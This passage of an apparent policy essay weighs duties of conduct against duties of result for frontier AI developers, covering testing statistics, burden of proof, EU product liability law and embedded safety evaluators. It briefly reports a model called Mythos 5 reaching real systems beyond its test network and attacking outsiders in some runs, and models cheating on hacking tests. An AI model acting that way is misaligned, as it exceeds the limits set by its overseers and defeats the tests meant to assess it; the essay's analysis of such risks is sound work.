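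A good record with earlier models is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n attempts should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the chance that a developer's next release is also safe would be 11 in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

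### Mathematical guarantees

A proof could in principle cover every case, including those that no tester thought of. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "Guaranteed Safe AI", an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

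In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs. One was that people and software could make mistakes in them. They thought better techniques might prevent most of these mistakes, and that has largely happened. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its formal specification requires. AI systems now write very large mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, so the labour of proving things is a much smaller barrier than it was.

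Littlewood and Strigini considered the other problem more fundamental. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the description may not match the world. Suppose that before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had proved that nothing Mythos 5 did could affect anyone outside the exercise. The proof would probably have assumed that the test network had no connection to the internet, as the instructions said. Every step of the proof could have been correct, and the model would still have reached the real systems.

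Even when proofs are easy to produce, safety regulators lack the exact statement that mathematicians start with. To prove that a model will never contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack, someone would have to describe the world's computer networks, their undiscovered flaws and the people who might attack or repair them. They would also have to distinguish harmful help from useful help, and no rule about the model's text alone can do that when attackers and repairers need the same information. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that strong guarantees about physical threats would need far better models of the world, and far more detailed data about its current state, than anyone has.

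Supporters of safety proofs can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and that a narrow system needs a much smaller world model. It may be feasible to prove that an AI controller never sends more current through a power line than the line can carry, because engineers understand the physics and can measure the current. Such proofs would be valuable for systems that do one job. Frontier models are harder to cover because their developers sell them for almost any job, although a verified filter could still restrict what a model does in a particular setting.

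### Results that a regulator can check in advance

A regulator can check whether a model has met a fixed test threshold. Suppose a law allows no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000 on questions drawn at random from a secret collection. If the model answered 30,000 such questions with no dangerous answers, the result would support compliance at 95% confidence, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test. The laboratory would need to give the model enough computing power and check for cheating, which AISI found in all its tests of hacking ability in 2026. The result would apply only to that collection of questions and that version of the model.

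A regulator can also check whether a developer has secured its model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Inspectors can examine who has access, how the computers connect to outside networks and whether a hired team can break in. They can confirm that the developer meets the standard, but not that nobody will ever steal the weights. Inspectors can also check in advance whether test environments are cut off from the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off as intended.

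No one can verify before release that a model will never act harmfully in untested conditions, or that no user will get past its safeguards. A regulator could enforce a duty of result for those harms only after they occur.

Evidence of danger is much easier to obtain than evidence of safety. Nine bad runs out of 43 were enough to show that Mythos 5 could attack outsiders, while 43 clean runs would have supported only the conclusion that its failure rate was below about 7%. Current methods can therefore support a rule that blocks a model after an adverse finding, as Anthropic proposed in June 2026. But requiring developers to demonstrate the absence of catastrophic risk would block every sufficiently capable model, unless the law also specified how much remaining doubt is acceptable and which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

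## Who must prove what

The burden of proof can change a safety duty as much as the duty's wording does. A developer that owes only reasonable care, but has to prove that it took that care, is liable whenever it cannot do so, much as if it had guaranteed a result. A duty of result does little for victims if they have to prove something about the model that nobody outside the company can find out.

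### What an incident reveals about care

Suppose one developer in five is careless, and that in a given year a careless developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident and a careful one has a 1% chance. Out of 1,000 developers, the 200 careless ones would have ten incidents on average and the 800 careful ones would have eight. After an incident, the probability that the developer was careless is therefore 10/18, or about 56%. Of the 982 developers without an incident, 190, or about 19%, are careless.

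So an incident raises the probability of carelessness from 20% to 56%, but a clean year lowers it by less than one percentage point. Even ten clean years would lower it only to about 14%. For harms a hundred times rarer, an incident would raise the probability just as much, but a clean year would leave it at 19.99%, so the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a developer is careful.

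The 56% figure depends on how common carelessness is, which nobody knows for frontier developers. If only one in ten were careless, the probability that a developer who had an incident was careless would be 36%. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. Even the 56% is only the probability that the developer was careless, not that carelessness caused the incident. The careless developers would have had two of their ten incidents anyway, so carelessness caused only eight of the 18, or 44%.

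Courts are reluctant to decide cases on statistics like these and usually want evidence about the particular defendant. The table shows who would pay after the 18 incidents, depending on how often such evidence reveals whether the developer was careful. It does not account for causation or external causes.

| Evidence reveals the truth in | Duty of conduct, victim must prove carelessness | Duty of conduct, developer must prove care | Duty of result |
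|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10 careless developers pay | 10 careless developers pay | All 18 pay |
| Half of cases | 5 careless developers pay | 10 careless and 4 careful developers pay | All 18 pay |
| No case | Nobody pays | All 18 pay | All 18 pay |

Who has the burden of proof matters only if the evidence can fail to show whether a developer was careful. If the evidence never shows this, a developer that must prove its care is in the same position as one that guarantees an outcome. Better records turn the duty back into one of conduct, because careful developers can then prove they were careful.

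### Inferences, presumptions and disclosure

In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong. The court let the accident count as evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

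American courts have traditionally let juries infer negligence from an accident if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and the victim did not contribute to it. In most states the jury does not have to draw that inference, and the victim still has the burden of proof.

The inference would suit some AI accidents much better than others. Engineers know how to keep a test network offline, so a court could reasonably treat the configuration error behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents like the falling barrel. The inference would suit an attack by a stranger who has found a new way around a model's safeguards less well, because careful developers can suffer such attacks too, and the stranger chose to carry it out.

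A presumption is stronger than an inference because the court must accept the presumed fact unless the defendant rebuts it. In some legal systems the defendant only has to produce contrary evidence, while in others it has to persuade the court.

A disclosure order leaves the burden of proof on the victim but gives them access to the developer's files. It works only if the files contain something useful and the developer hands them over, so lawmakers often combine it with a presumption against a party that withholds evidence. Full reversal of the burden goes furthest, because the developer must prove from the start that it took care, as French employers must, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

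### A hacked tax agency

In July 2019, Bulgarians learned that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and published personal data about more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security measures were lacking. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice (CJEU) how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

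In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023, case C-340/21), the CJEU sided with the agency on one point and with the woman on another. On the first, it held that the hack did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate. The GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, not measures that prevent every breach. It also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance, which would be pointless if every breach automatically proved a violation.

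But the agency, not the woman, had to prove that its security was appropriate. The judges relied on the same requirement to demonstrate compliance, and added two practical reasons. Organisations that must prove their security have more incentive to improve it, and the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what was wrong with a computer system they had never seen. The court's adviser took a similar approach, which SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023) describes as liability for presumed fault.

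The CJEU also said that a national court weighing the agency's proof must examine what the measures were, how the agency applied them and how well they worked in practice. The court may not treat an expert's report as always necessary or as sufficient by itself. The agency does not escape liability just because criminals carried out the attack. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage, for example by showing that any lapse on its part did not cause it.

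This is close to an attenuated duty of result on Colson's scale of civil-law duties. Under the same rule, a frontier developer whose model weights were stolen would have to show that its security had been good enough for something so valuable, but the theft alone would not make it liable. Courts might not extend the rule to AI law on their own, because it rests on the GDPR's general requirement to demonstrate compliance, while the AI Act's article 55 has no equally broad clause and gives victims no right to compensation. A legislature that wants the rule to apply to AI should put it in the statute.

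### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), starts from the opposite position. It imposes strict liability, so the manufacturer must pay for damage that a defective product causes, but it leaves the burden of proof on the victim. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

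Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to their property or loss of their data. The directive excludes data used for work and property used only for work. After an attack on a power grid, a household could therefore claim for a burst boiler if the other conditions were met, but the electricity company could not claim for its ruined equipment.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn after release and any relevant safety rules. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. According to the explanatory recitals of the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

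Under this test, a court judges the model rather than the developer's conduct, but the two can be hard to separate. The public can hardly expect every chatbot to resist every attacker, so a court deciding how much resistance people may expect will probably consider what safeguards were available, much as it would in a negligence case. Under European Union law, a manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe just by warning users of everything that might go wrong.

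Suppose an AI agent that manages a family's heating switches it off in freezing weather, and the pipes burst and flood the house. The family must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several steps.

1. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
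2. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Breaking a safety rule includes lacking a means of keeping logs that the law requires.
3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.
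4. If the family still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, it needs to show only that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume it.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth step matters most for AI, and the European Union gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. A family does not have to explain how the model works to show that the case is difficult. If the earlier figures described defective and sound models instead of careless and careful developers, a 56% probability would not prove a defect in a country that normally requires near-certainty, but it might well be enough to show that a defect is likely. The recitals describe this approach as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", but where neither side can find out what the model did, the practical effect could be much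 the same.

The directive also gives careful developers a narrow defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which generally continues while the company can still update the software. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may therefore have to keep up with new research for as long as it offers the model.

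Researchers already know that models can develop unexpected abilities and that attackers find new ways around safeguards. A victim could argue that the resulting defects are therefore discoverable. The developer would reply that knowing about a general risk is different from being able to find a particular flaw. The directive's standard is whether the defect itself "could be discovered". This supports the developer only if no available test would have revealed the defect.

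Member states can remove this defence by keeping existing laws that do so, or by adopting new ones for specific categories of product if those laws are proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore try to make frontier developers liable for undiscoverable defects, which would bring the rule closer to a pure duty of result. Victims would still need to establish a defect, either by proving it or by relying on a presumption.

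### Before a model is released

Even before release, when no one has been harmed, either the developer or the government must lose if the tests are inconclusive. Suppose the law allows a model to take a harmful action in no more than one test run in 100, and a model completes 100 independent runs without one. By the rule of three, this shows with about 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so the developer has not shown that the model meets the limit. To show with similar confidence that the model exceeds the limit, the government would need at least four harmful runs out of 100, so with three or fewer, neither side can prove its case.

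If the developer must show that a model is safe, it cannot release the model until it does. Early versions of California's SB 1047 leaned toward this approach. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous, so the developer could release it unless the government did so.

The Senate negotiators' idea of requiring proof of reasonable steps lies between the two. The developer still has to produce evidence, but about its own work. A hundred clean runs might be enough if a prudent developer would have stopped testing there. Ignoring two harmful runs could be a breach even though they would not prove that the model exceeds the limit, because a prudent developer would probably investigate them before release.

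These rules also affect how much evidence is produced. The developer in this example can run another 200 tests and, if they are all clean, show that the model meets the limit. A developer with the burden of proof has a reason to run them. If the government has the burden, the developer may prefer to leave the question open, and the government can settle it only if it has access to the model and people who can test it.

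### Records and disagreement inside the company

A developer that wants to prove it took care needs records from before the incident. Logs can show what the model did and which warnings reached employees. Test records should include failures, because if a file contains only successes, someone may have left the failures out. A court can also examine the system itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would help expose a company with impressive policies but weak safeguards. But a court would still need the company's internal documents to find out whether managers knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

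Internal dissent can be evidence for either side. *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised safety concerns. Their objections are evidence of care because OpenAI cancelled the release, but they would have been strong evidence that the company knew of the risk if it had released the model and the harm they feared had occurred. A record with no disagreement is less reassuring than it looks, since employees may have learned not to write down their doubts.

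Some companies ask for criticism in advance. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it received an unredacted draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR (2025) also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its argument depended on, but could not publish the answers. Such a checklist could be valuable in court because it records what the company was willing to confirm before anything went wrong.

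### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic had a veto over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

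Anthropic can still require redactions, and it soon did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

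Access to private documents still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version expressed less certainty and called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A victim or regulator with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

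OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to say publicly what limited its work.

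Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short of the promise. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

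Whether a narrow assessment hurts the developer depends on who has the burden of proof. If victims have to prove carelessness, their case will also lack whatever the evaluators did not see. If the developer has to prove it took care, a report on one part of one model's training leaves most of that unproven, so the developer has a reason to offer wider access. Redactions likewise hurt the side that has the burden of proof. A court or regulator could order the developer to disclose the full evidence in confidence, and could presume that the evidence was unfavorable if the developer refused.

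*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, its authority depends on Anthropic's permission, and some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties and noted that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, especially when it disagrees with the company. A court could follow the Bulgarian case and treat an evaluator's report as useful but not conclusive evidence.

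### The temptation not to look

Ramakrishnan's warning that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating risks applies to record-keeping duties too. If a company must keep every test result and victims can later obtain those records, its lawyers may advise it to run fewer tests.

But this strategy works only if the victim has the burden of proof. A developer that must prove it took care will lose if it has no evidence. The European directive also makes ignorance less useful, because the defence it allows depends on what anyone could have discovered. A legislature can go further by making certain tests compulsory, so that failing to run them is itself a breach.

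Lawmakers can also limit how victims use some evidence. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly because allowing this might discourage repairs. A similar rule for AI could stop victims from using a safeguard added after an incident as proof that the old ones were inadequate. Extending that protection to warnings written before an incident would be much riskier, because it could keep the best evidence that a company knew of the danger and ignored it out of court.

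The objection still mostly applies to dangers that nobody has listed yet, because a developer that looks for them might find something that forces it to delay a release. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they choose what to investigate, but a developer that sets the scope can still steer them away from questions it would rather not have answered.

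## The arguments for each kind of duty, premise by premise

Shifting the burden of proof can make a duty of conduct almost as strict as a duty of result, but legislatures must still choose which one developers owe. Five main arguments support duties of conduct, and five support duties of result. Stating the premises of each argument shows where it can be challenged.

### Nobody can owe what they cannot ensure

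1. The law should bind people only to results that they can ensure.
2. No developer can ensure that its model will never contribute to a catastrophe.
3. Therefore the law should not bind developers to that result.

This argument draws on the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version in which people are obligated to do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller applied the idea to law, arguing that ordering someone to do the impossible conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination" (quoted in Catholic University of America, *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”*).

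But being able to do something does not mean being able to ensure it. A basketball player can make a free throw without being able to guarantee it. The argument therefore needs the principle that people can owe only what they can ensure, which is stronger than the one Vranas defends. The law does not follow this stronger principle. A carrier owes delivery even though it does not control everything that happens on the road, and a debtor who has lost everything still owes the debt.

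In 2023 the legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith went further and argued that a legal system is better if it allows some impossible obligations. One of his examples is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a nineteenth-century English case about a man whose hayrick caught fire and burned down his neighbour's house. The man said he was not intelligent enough to foresee the danger, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. Wilmot-Smith thinks this standard is easier for courts to apply than one that varies with each defendant's abilities. *Legal Obligation and Ability* replies that a standard the defendant cannot meet gives him no guidance, and that the state cannot force anyone to do the impossible. Courts could instead presume that defendants have ordinary abilities and let them prove otherwise.

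The hayrick case concerned reasonable care, so the principle that "ought implies can" challenges duties of conduct too. Gardner considered the objection that some people cannot meet the standard of care however hard they try. He replied that the law still requires them to try, only harder. If that answer is acceptable for a farmer, the principle gives little reason to prefer a duty of conduct for developers.

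A developer can decline to build or release a model, even though the limits of testing mean it can't ensure the model's safety once people are using it. Gardner points out in *Reasons and Abilities* that Kant himself reasoned that if someone ought to do something, they must be able to do it. A Kantian might therefore say that because a developer ought not to cause mass deaths, it must be able to avoid causing them, if only by building nothing.

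Supporters of the argument can answer that this ability may not last, since a developer cannot get a model's files back once strangers have downloaded them. That would be a good objection to a duty the legislature created after the download, but not to one that already applied when the developer chose to publish the files.

### Blame should not depend on luck

1. People deserve blame only for what they control.
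2. Whether a careful developer's model contributes to a catastrophe depends partly on things it does not control, such as who tries to misuse the model.
3. The law should find a breach of duty only where someone deserves blame.
4. Therefore a careful developer should not be in breach when its model does harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the opening premise the Control Principle. Suppose two conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the way. According to the principle, they are equally to blame. A duty of conduct treats the drivers alike, as it would two developers that skipped the same test, whereas under a duty of result only the driver who hit the child has done wrong.

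The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who with Bernard Williams made the problem of moral luck famous in the 1970s, doubted that anyone could consistently judge people only for what they control. Besides outcomes, luck affects people's circumstances, their characters and the causes of their choices. If none of that counts, what is left to judge shrinks "to an extensionless point". A developer may be careful only because its investors are patient or its founders are nervous by temperament, and neither is entirely to its credit. A supporter of duties of conduct can reply that the law does not have to solve the problem of free will to recognize that a company can decide whether to run a test but not who will attack a power grid.

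Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people sympathise with him, but they also recognise that he has a connection to the death that a bystander does not. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires. Both ideas suggest that a careful developer should do something for the victims, but neither implies that the developer did wrong.

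The premise that breach requires blame is the weakest. A haulier must pay for a parcel it loses even if the driver did nothing wrong. Criminal law is much more concerned with blame, yet American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the intended victim survived only by luck. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute, punishes some attempts as severely as the completed crimes. The argument from luck is therefore a good reason not to imprison or heavily fine a careful developer's managers, but it does little to justify denying compensation to people the developer harms.

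A duty of conduct does not remove luck entirely. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judged cases that differed only in their outcomes. Those who saw both cases tended to blame the agents equally, but those who saw only one blamed the agent more when the harm was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. A court normally sees only the case in which the disaster happened, so it may find a careful developer negligent.

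### A duty that applies only after a catastrophe comes too late

1. A safety duty is worth having only if it guides developers beforehand or allows effective punishment afterwards.
2. A developer does not breach a duty to prevent a catastrophe until the catastrophe happens.
3. By then the duty can no longer guide the developer, and no punishment can match the harm.
4. Therefore a duty to prevent catastrophes is not worth having.

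Ramakrishnan accepts much of this, which is why he now wants regulation before release. But a duty can guide people before anyone breaks it. Laws against murder influence many people who never kill anyone, and a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to prevent one.

The best reply is that a duty to guarantee an outcome has only a weak influence when the outcome to be prevented is rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, there is only about a 0.5% chance that one will happen during a chief executive's five years in office. A duty that names only the outcome also leaves engineers to work out how to meet it, while a required test is much easier to follow.

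A duty of result can still apply before a catastrophe if it covers what evaluators find instead of the catastrophe itself, as Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Courts can also sometimes forbid a threatened wrong, but a claimant who could show only a one-in-a-thousand risk probably couldn't get such an order.

Whether punishment comes too late depends on the size of the harm. The largest developers could pay the damages from a billion-dollar cyberattack, and the courts would still be working normally. But no penalty would come close to matching the harm from an engineered pandemic that killed millions. A duty attached only to the outcome is clearly not enough for a disaster on that scale, though it could still supplement duties that apply before release.

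### A guarantee would amount to a ban

1. A developer can be certain of keeping a guarantee against catastrophe only if it never releases a frontier model.
2. Law-abiding developers will not give a guarantee that they might break.
3. A guarantee would therefore stop them from releasing frontier models.
4. A legislature should not ban a technology without saying so.
5. Therefore it should not require a guarantee.

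Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI, made a similar argument against an early version of California's SB 1047 in 2024. He thought nobody could ensure the safety of a raw model that others could adapt to any purpose, so the bill might have prevented developers from releasing large models openly.

Law-abiding companies sometimes make promises that they might break. Delivery companies know that they will lose some parcels, so they insure against the losses and charge accordingly. Whether a guarantee stops developers from releasing a model depends on the penalty for breaking it. A rich developer may accept the risk if the only penalty is compensation, but most developers would probably hold the model back if their managers could go to prison. A guarantee might then drive out the companies that take the law seriously and leave only those most willing to take the risk, which would be worse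 than a ban that applied to everyone.

People who want a ban on superintelligence may agree that a guarantee amounts to a ban and not see that as a problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods, because it would kill everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until building it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

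But they should still argue for the ban openly. Legislators who vote for a ban must define what it covers, who is exempt and when it ends, as the statement partly did by setting conditions for lifting it. If they vote for a guarantee instead, the answers depend on how much risk each company will take and how a judge interprets "contribute to a catastrophe". The objection is also much weaker against a duty of result that specifies an acceptable level of risk. Drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, but they do not have to prove that it will never kill a patient.

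### A whole industry can be careless

1. Courts judge a developer's care largely by comparing it with other developers.
2. All frontier developers may be taking too little care.
3. So a developer could fulfil a duty of conduct while taking too little care.
4. A duty of result does not depend on what other developers do.
5. Therefore the law should impose a duty of result.

The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 share the worry behind this argument, although their letter does not ask for a duty of result. Nobody has measured whether developers as a group take too little care. But Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone partly because less careful competitors would continue, which suggests that competition influences how cautious companies are willing to be.

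Courts do not have to accept an industry's customary practices as sufficient, and one court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though most tugs had none. Legislatures can also set a higher standard. Kierans and colleagues point to the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in 2025, which defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law".

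Supporters of a duty of result can answer that a court or legislature has to know that a better safeguard exists before requiring it. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. If all of them have neglected the same line of research, no expert witness can say what that research would have produced. A duty of result doesn't require such testimony, because the harm establishes the breach. Under that duty, though, an industry could remain careless until the first disaster. A government test might reveal the problem earlier, but only if someone outside the industry knew what to test for.

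### Companies can comply on paper

1. Regulators enforce duties about process mainly by checking that a company has taken the required steps.
2. A company can take every required step and still make a dangerous product.
3. Companies under commercial pressure will often do so.
4. Therefore the law should require a safe result instead.

Critics of process duties can point to the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version in March 2017, but two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

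According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents but did not tell the FAA. After the crashes, Boeing blamed "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about how pilots would react.

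After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the FAA in a letter that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance", and a draft FAA review also found no breach of the regulations. Fortune (2020) reported that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, complained that the plane was "compliant and not safe". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but they relied on Boeing's letter and the FAA's draft review for its findings on compliance.

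The FAA had also let some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure". An AI developer's staff could face similar pressure when they assess a model against their company's own safety framework.

But Boeing had not complied as fully as it claimed. In 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A general duty of reasonable care would also have required Boeing to disclose the simulator result, since a prudent manufacturer would have done so. The case is therefore stronger evidence against checklists than against duties of conduct. It does not clearly favour duties of result either, because the plane had passed an official assessment that relied on false assumptions. An AI developer could likewise pass a required test that relied on false assumptions.

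Research on compliance is also mixed. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many employers responded to civil rights law by setting up anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. Federal judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, found better results in a 2007 study of about 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants in 14 states that required them to plan how they would prevent pollution reduced their toxic releases more than the others did. Planning duties can therefore change what companies do. But a developer preparing for a rare catastrophe doesn't get the kind of feedback that these plants could get by measuring their releases every year.

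### The people at risk did not consent

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it and cannot protect themselves, unless one answers for any harm that follows.
2. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have not agreed to the risk and cannot protect themselves.
3. Therefore developers should answer for the harm, however careful they were.

A simple objection is that everyone imposes risks on strangers, such as by driving to work. The legal scholar George Fletcher answered this in 1972. He argued that drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, so a driver who takes care owes nothing more. A pilot exposes people on the ground to a risk they don't impose in return, so the pilot should compensate them for harm even without fault. A household that could lose its heating in an AI-assisted cyberattack is like the people on the ground, since it poses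 no comparable risk to the developer.

The claim that nobody has agreed to the risk is also disputable. Legislatures accept risks on citizens' behalf when they set speed limits, and could do the same for AI. But a legislature in Washington cannot consent for people in Kenya or Peru, who could suffer from the same model and have no vote on it.

A more serious difficulty is that developers impose the risk when they release the model, whether or not harm follows. Compensation does not give people a choice about bearing that risk, and those who die cannot be compensated. If consent is what matters, the natural remedy is to require public permission before release, for example through a licence.

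Human rights law takes a similar approach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges governments to regulate AI, including by requiring those involved to "take practical measures to ensure the effective protection of citizens". The European Court of Human Rights used this language in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby. Although the residents were poor and had little protection, the court required practical measures, not a guarantee of safety. Lack of consent is therefore a good reason for licensing and compensation, but it does not show that a careful developer has breached a duty.

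### Nobody can undo the harm

1. Some AI catastrophes would be irreversible, and no payment could make up for them.
2. The victims of such a catastrophe would be no better off because the developer had been careful.
3. Therefore the law should require developers to prevent it, not only to try.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot deal with threats to humanity's survival by trial and error, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. If such a catastrophe happened, neither the developer's care nor a court's finding that it had broken a duty of result would comfort anyone. The better rule for potential victims is the one that makes the catastrophe less likely, and a duty of result does not always do that when the developer cannot pay for the harm.

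The argument works better as a reason to wait. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of $200 billion. Another year of research would reveal whether it is dangerous, at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits. Releasing it now is worth $3 billion on average, since the expected loss is $2 billion. Waiting is worth $3.96 billion, because the model has a 99% chance of proving safe and bringing the remaining $4 billion. If the developer could instead withdraw a dangerous model after $10 billion in damage, releasing it immediately would be worth $4.9 billion, so waiting would be a mistake.

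A supporter of duties of conduct can reply that a prudent developer would make the same calculation and wait. That is true, but a developer in a race has an incentive to estimate the risk at 0.1%, which would favour immediate release. A fixed duty to hold the model back until the research is complete leaves less room for such estimates, and any developer can comply with it. But if the research would not reveal the danger, the delay costs $1 billion without preventing any harm.

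### The developer knows most about the risk

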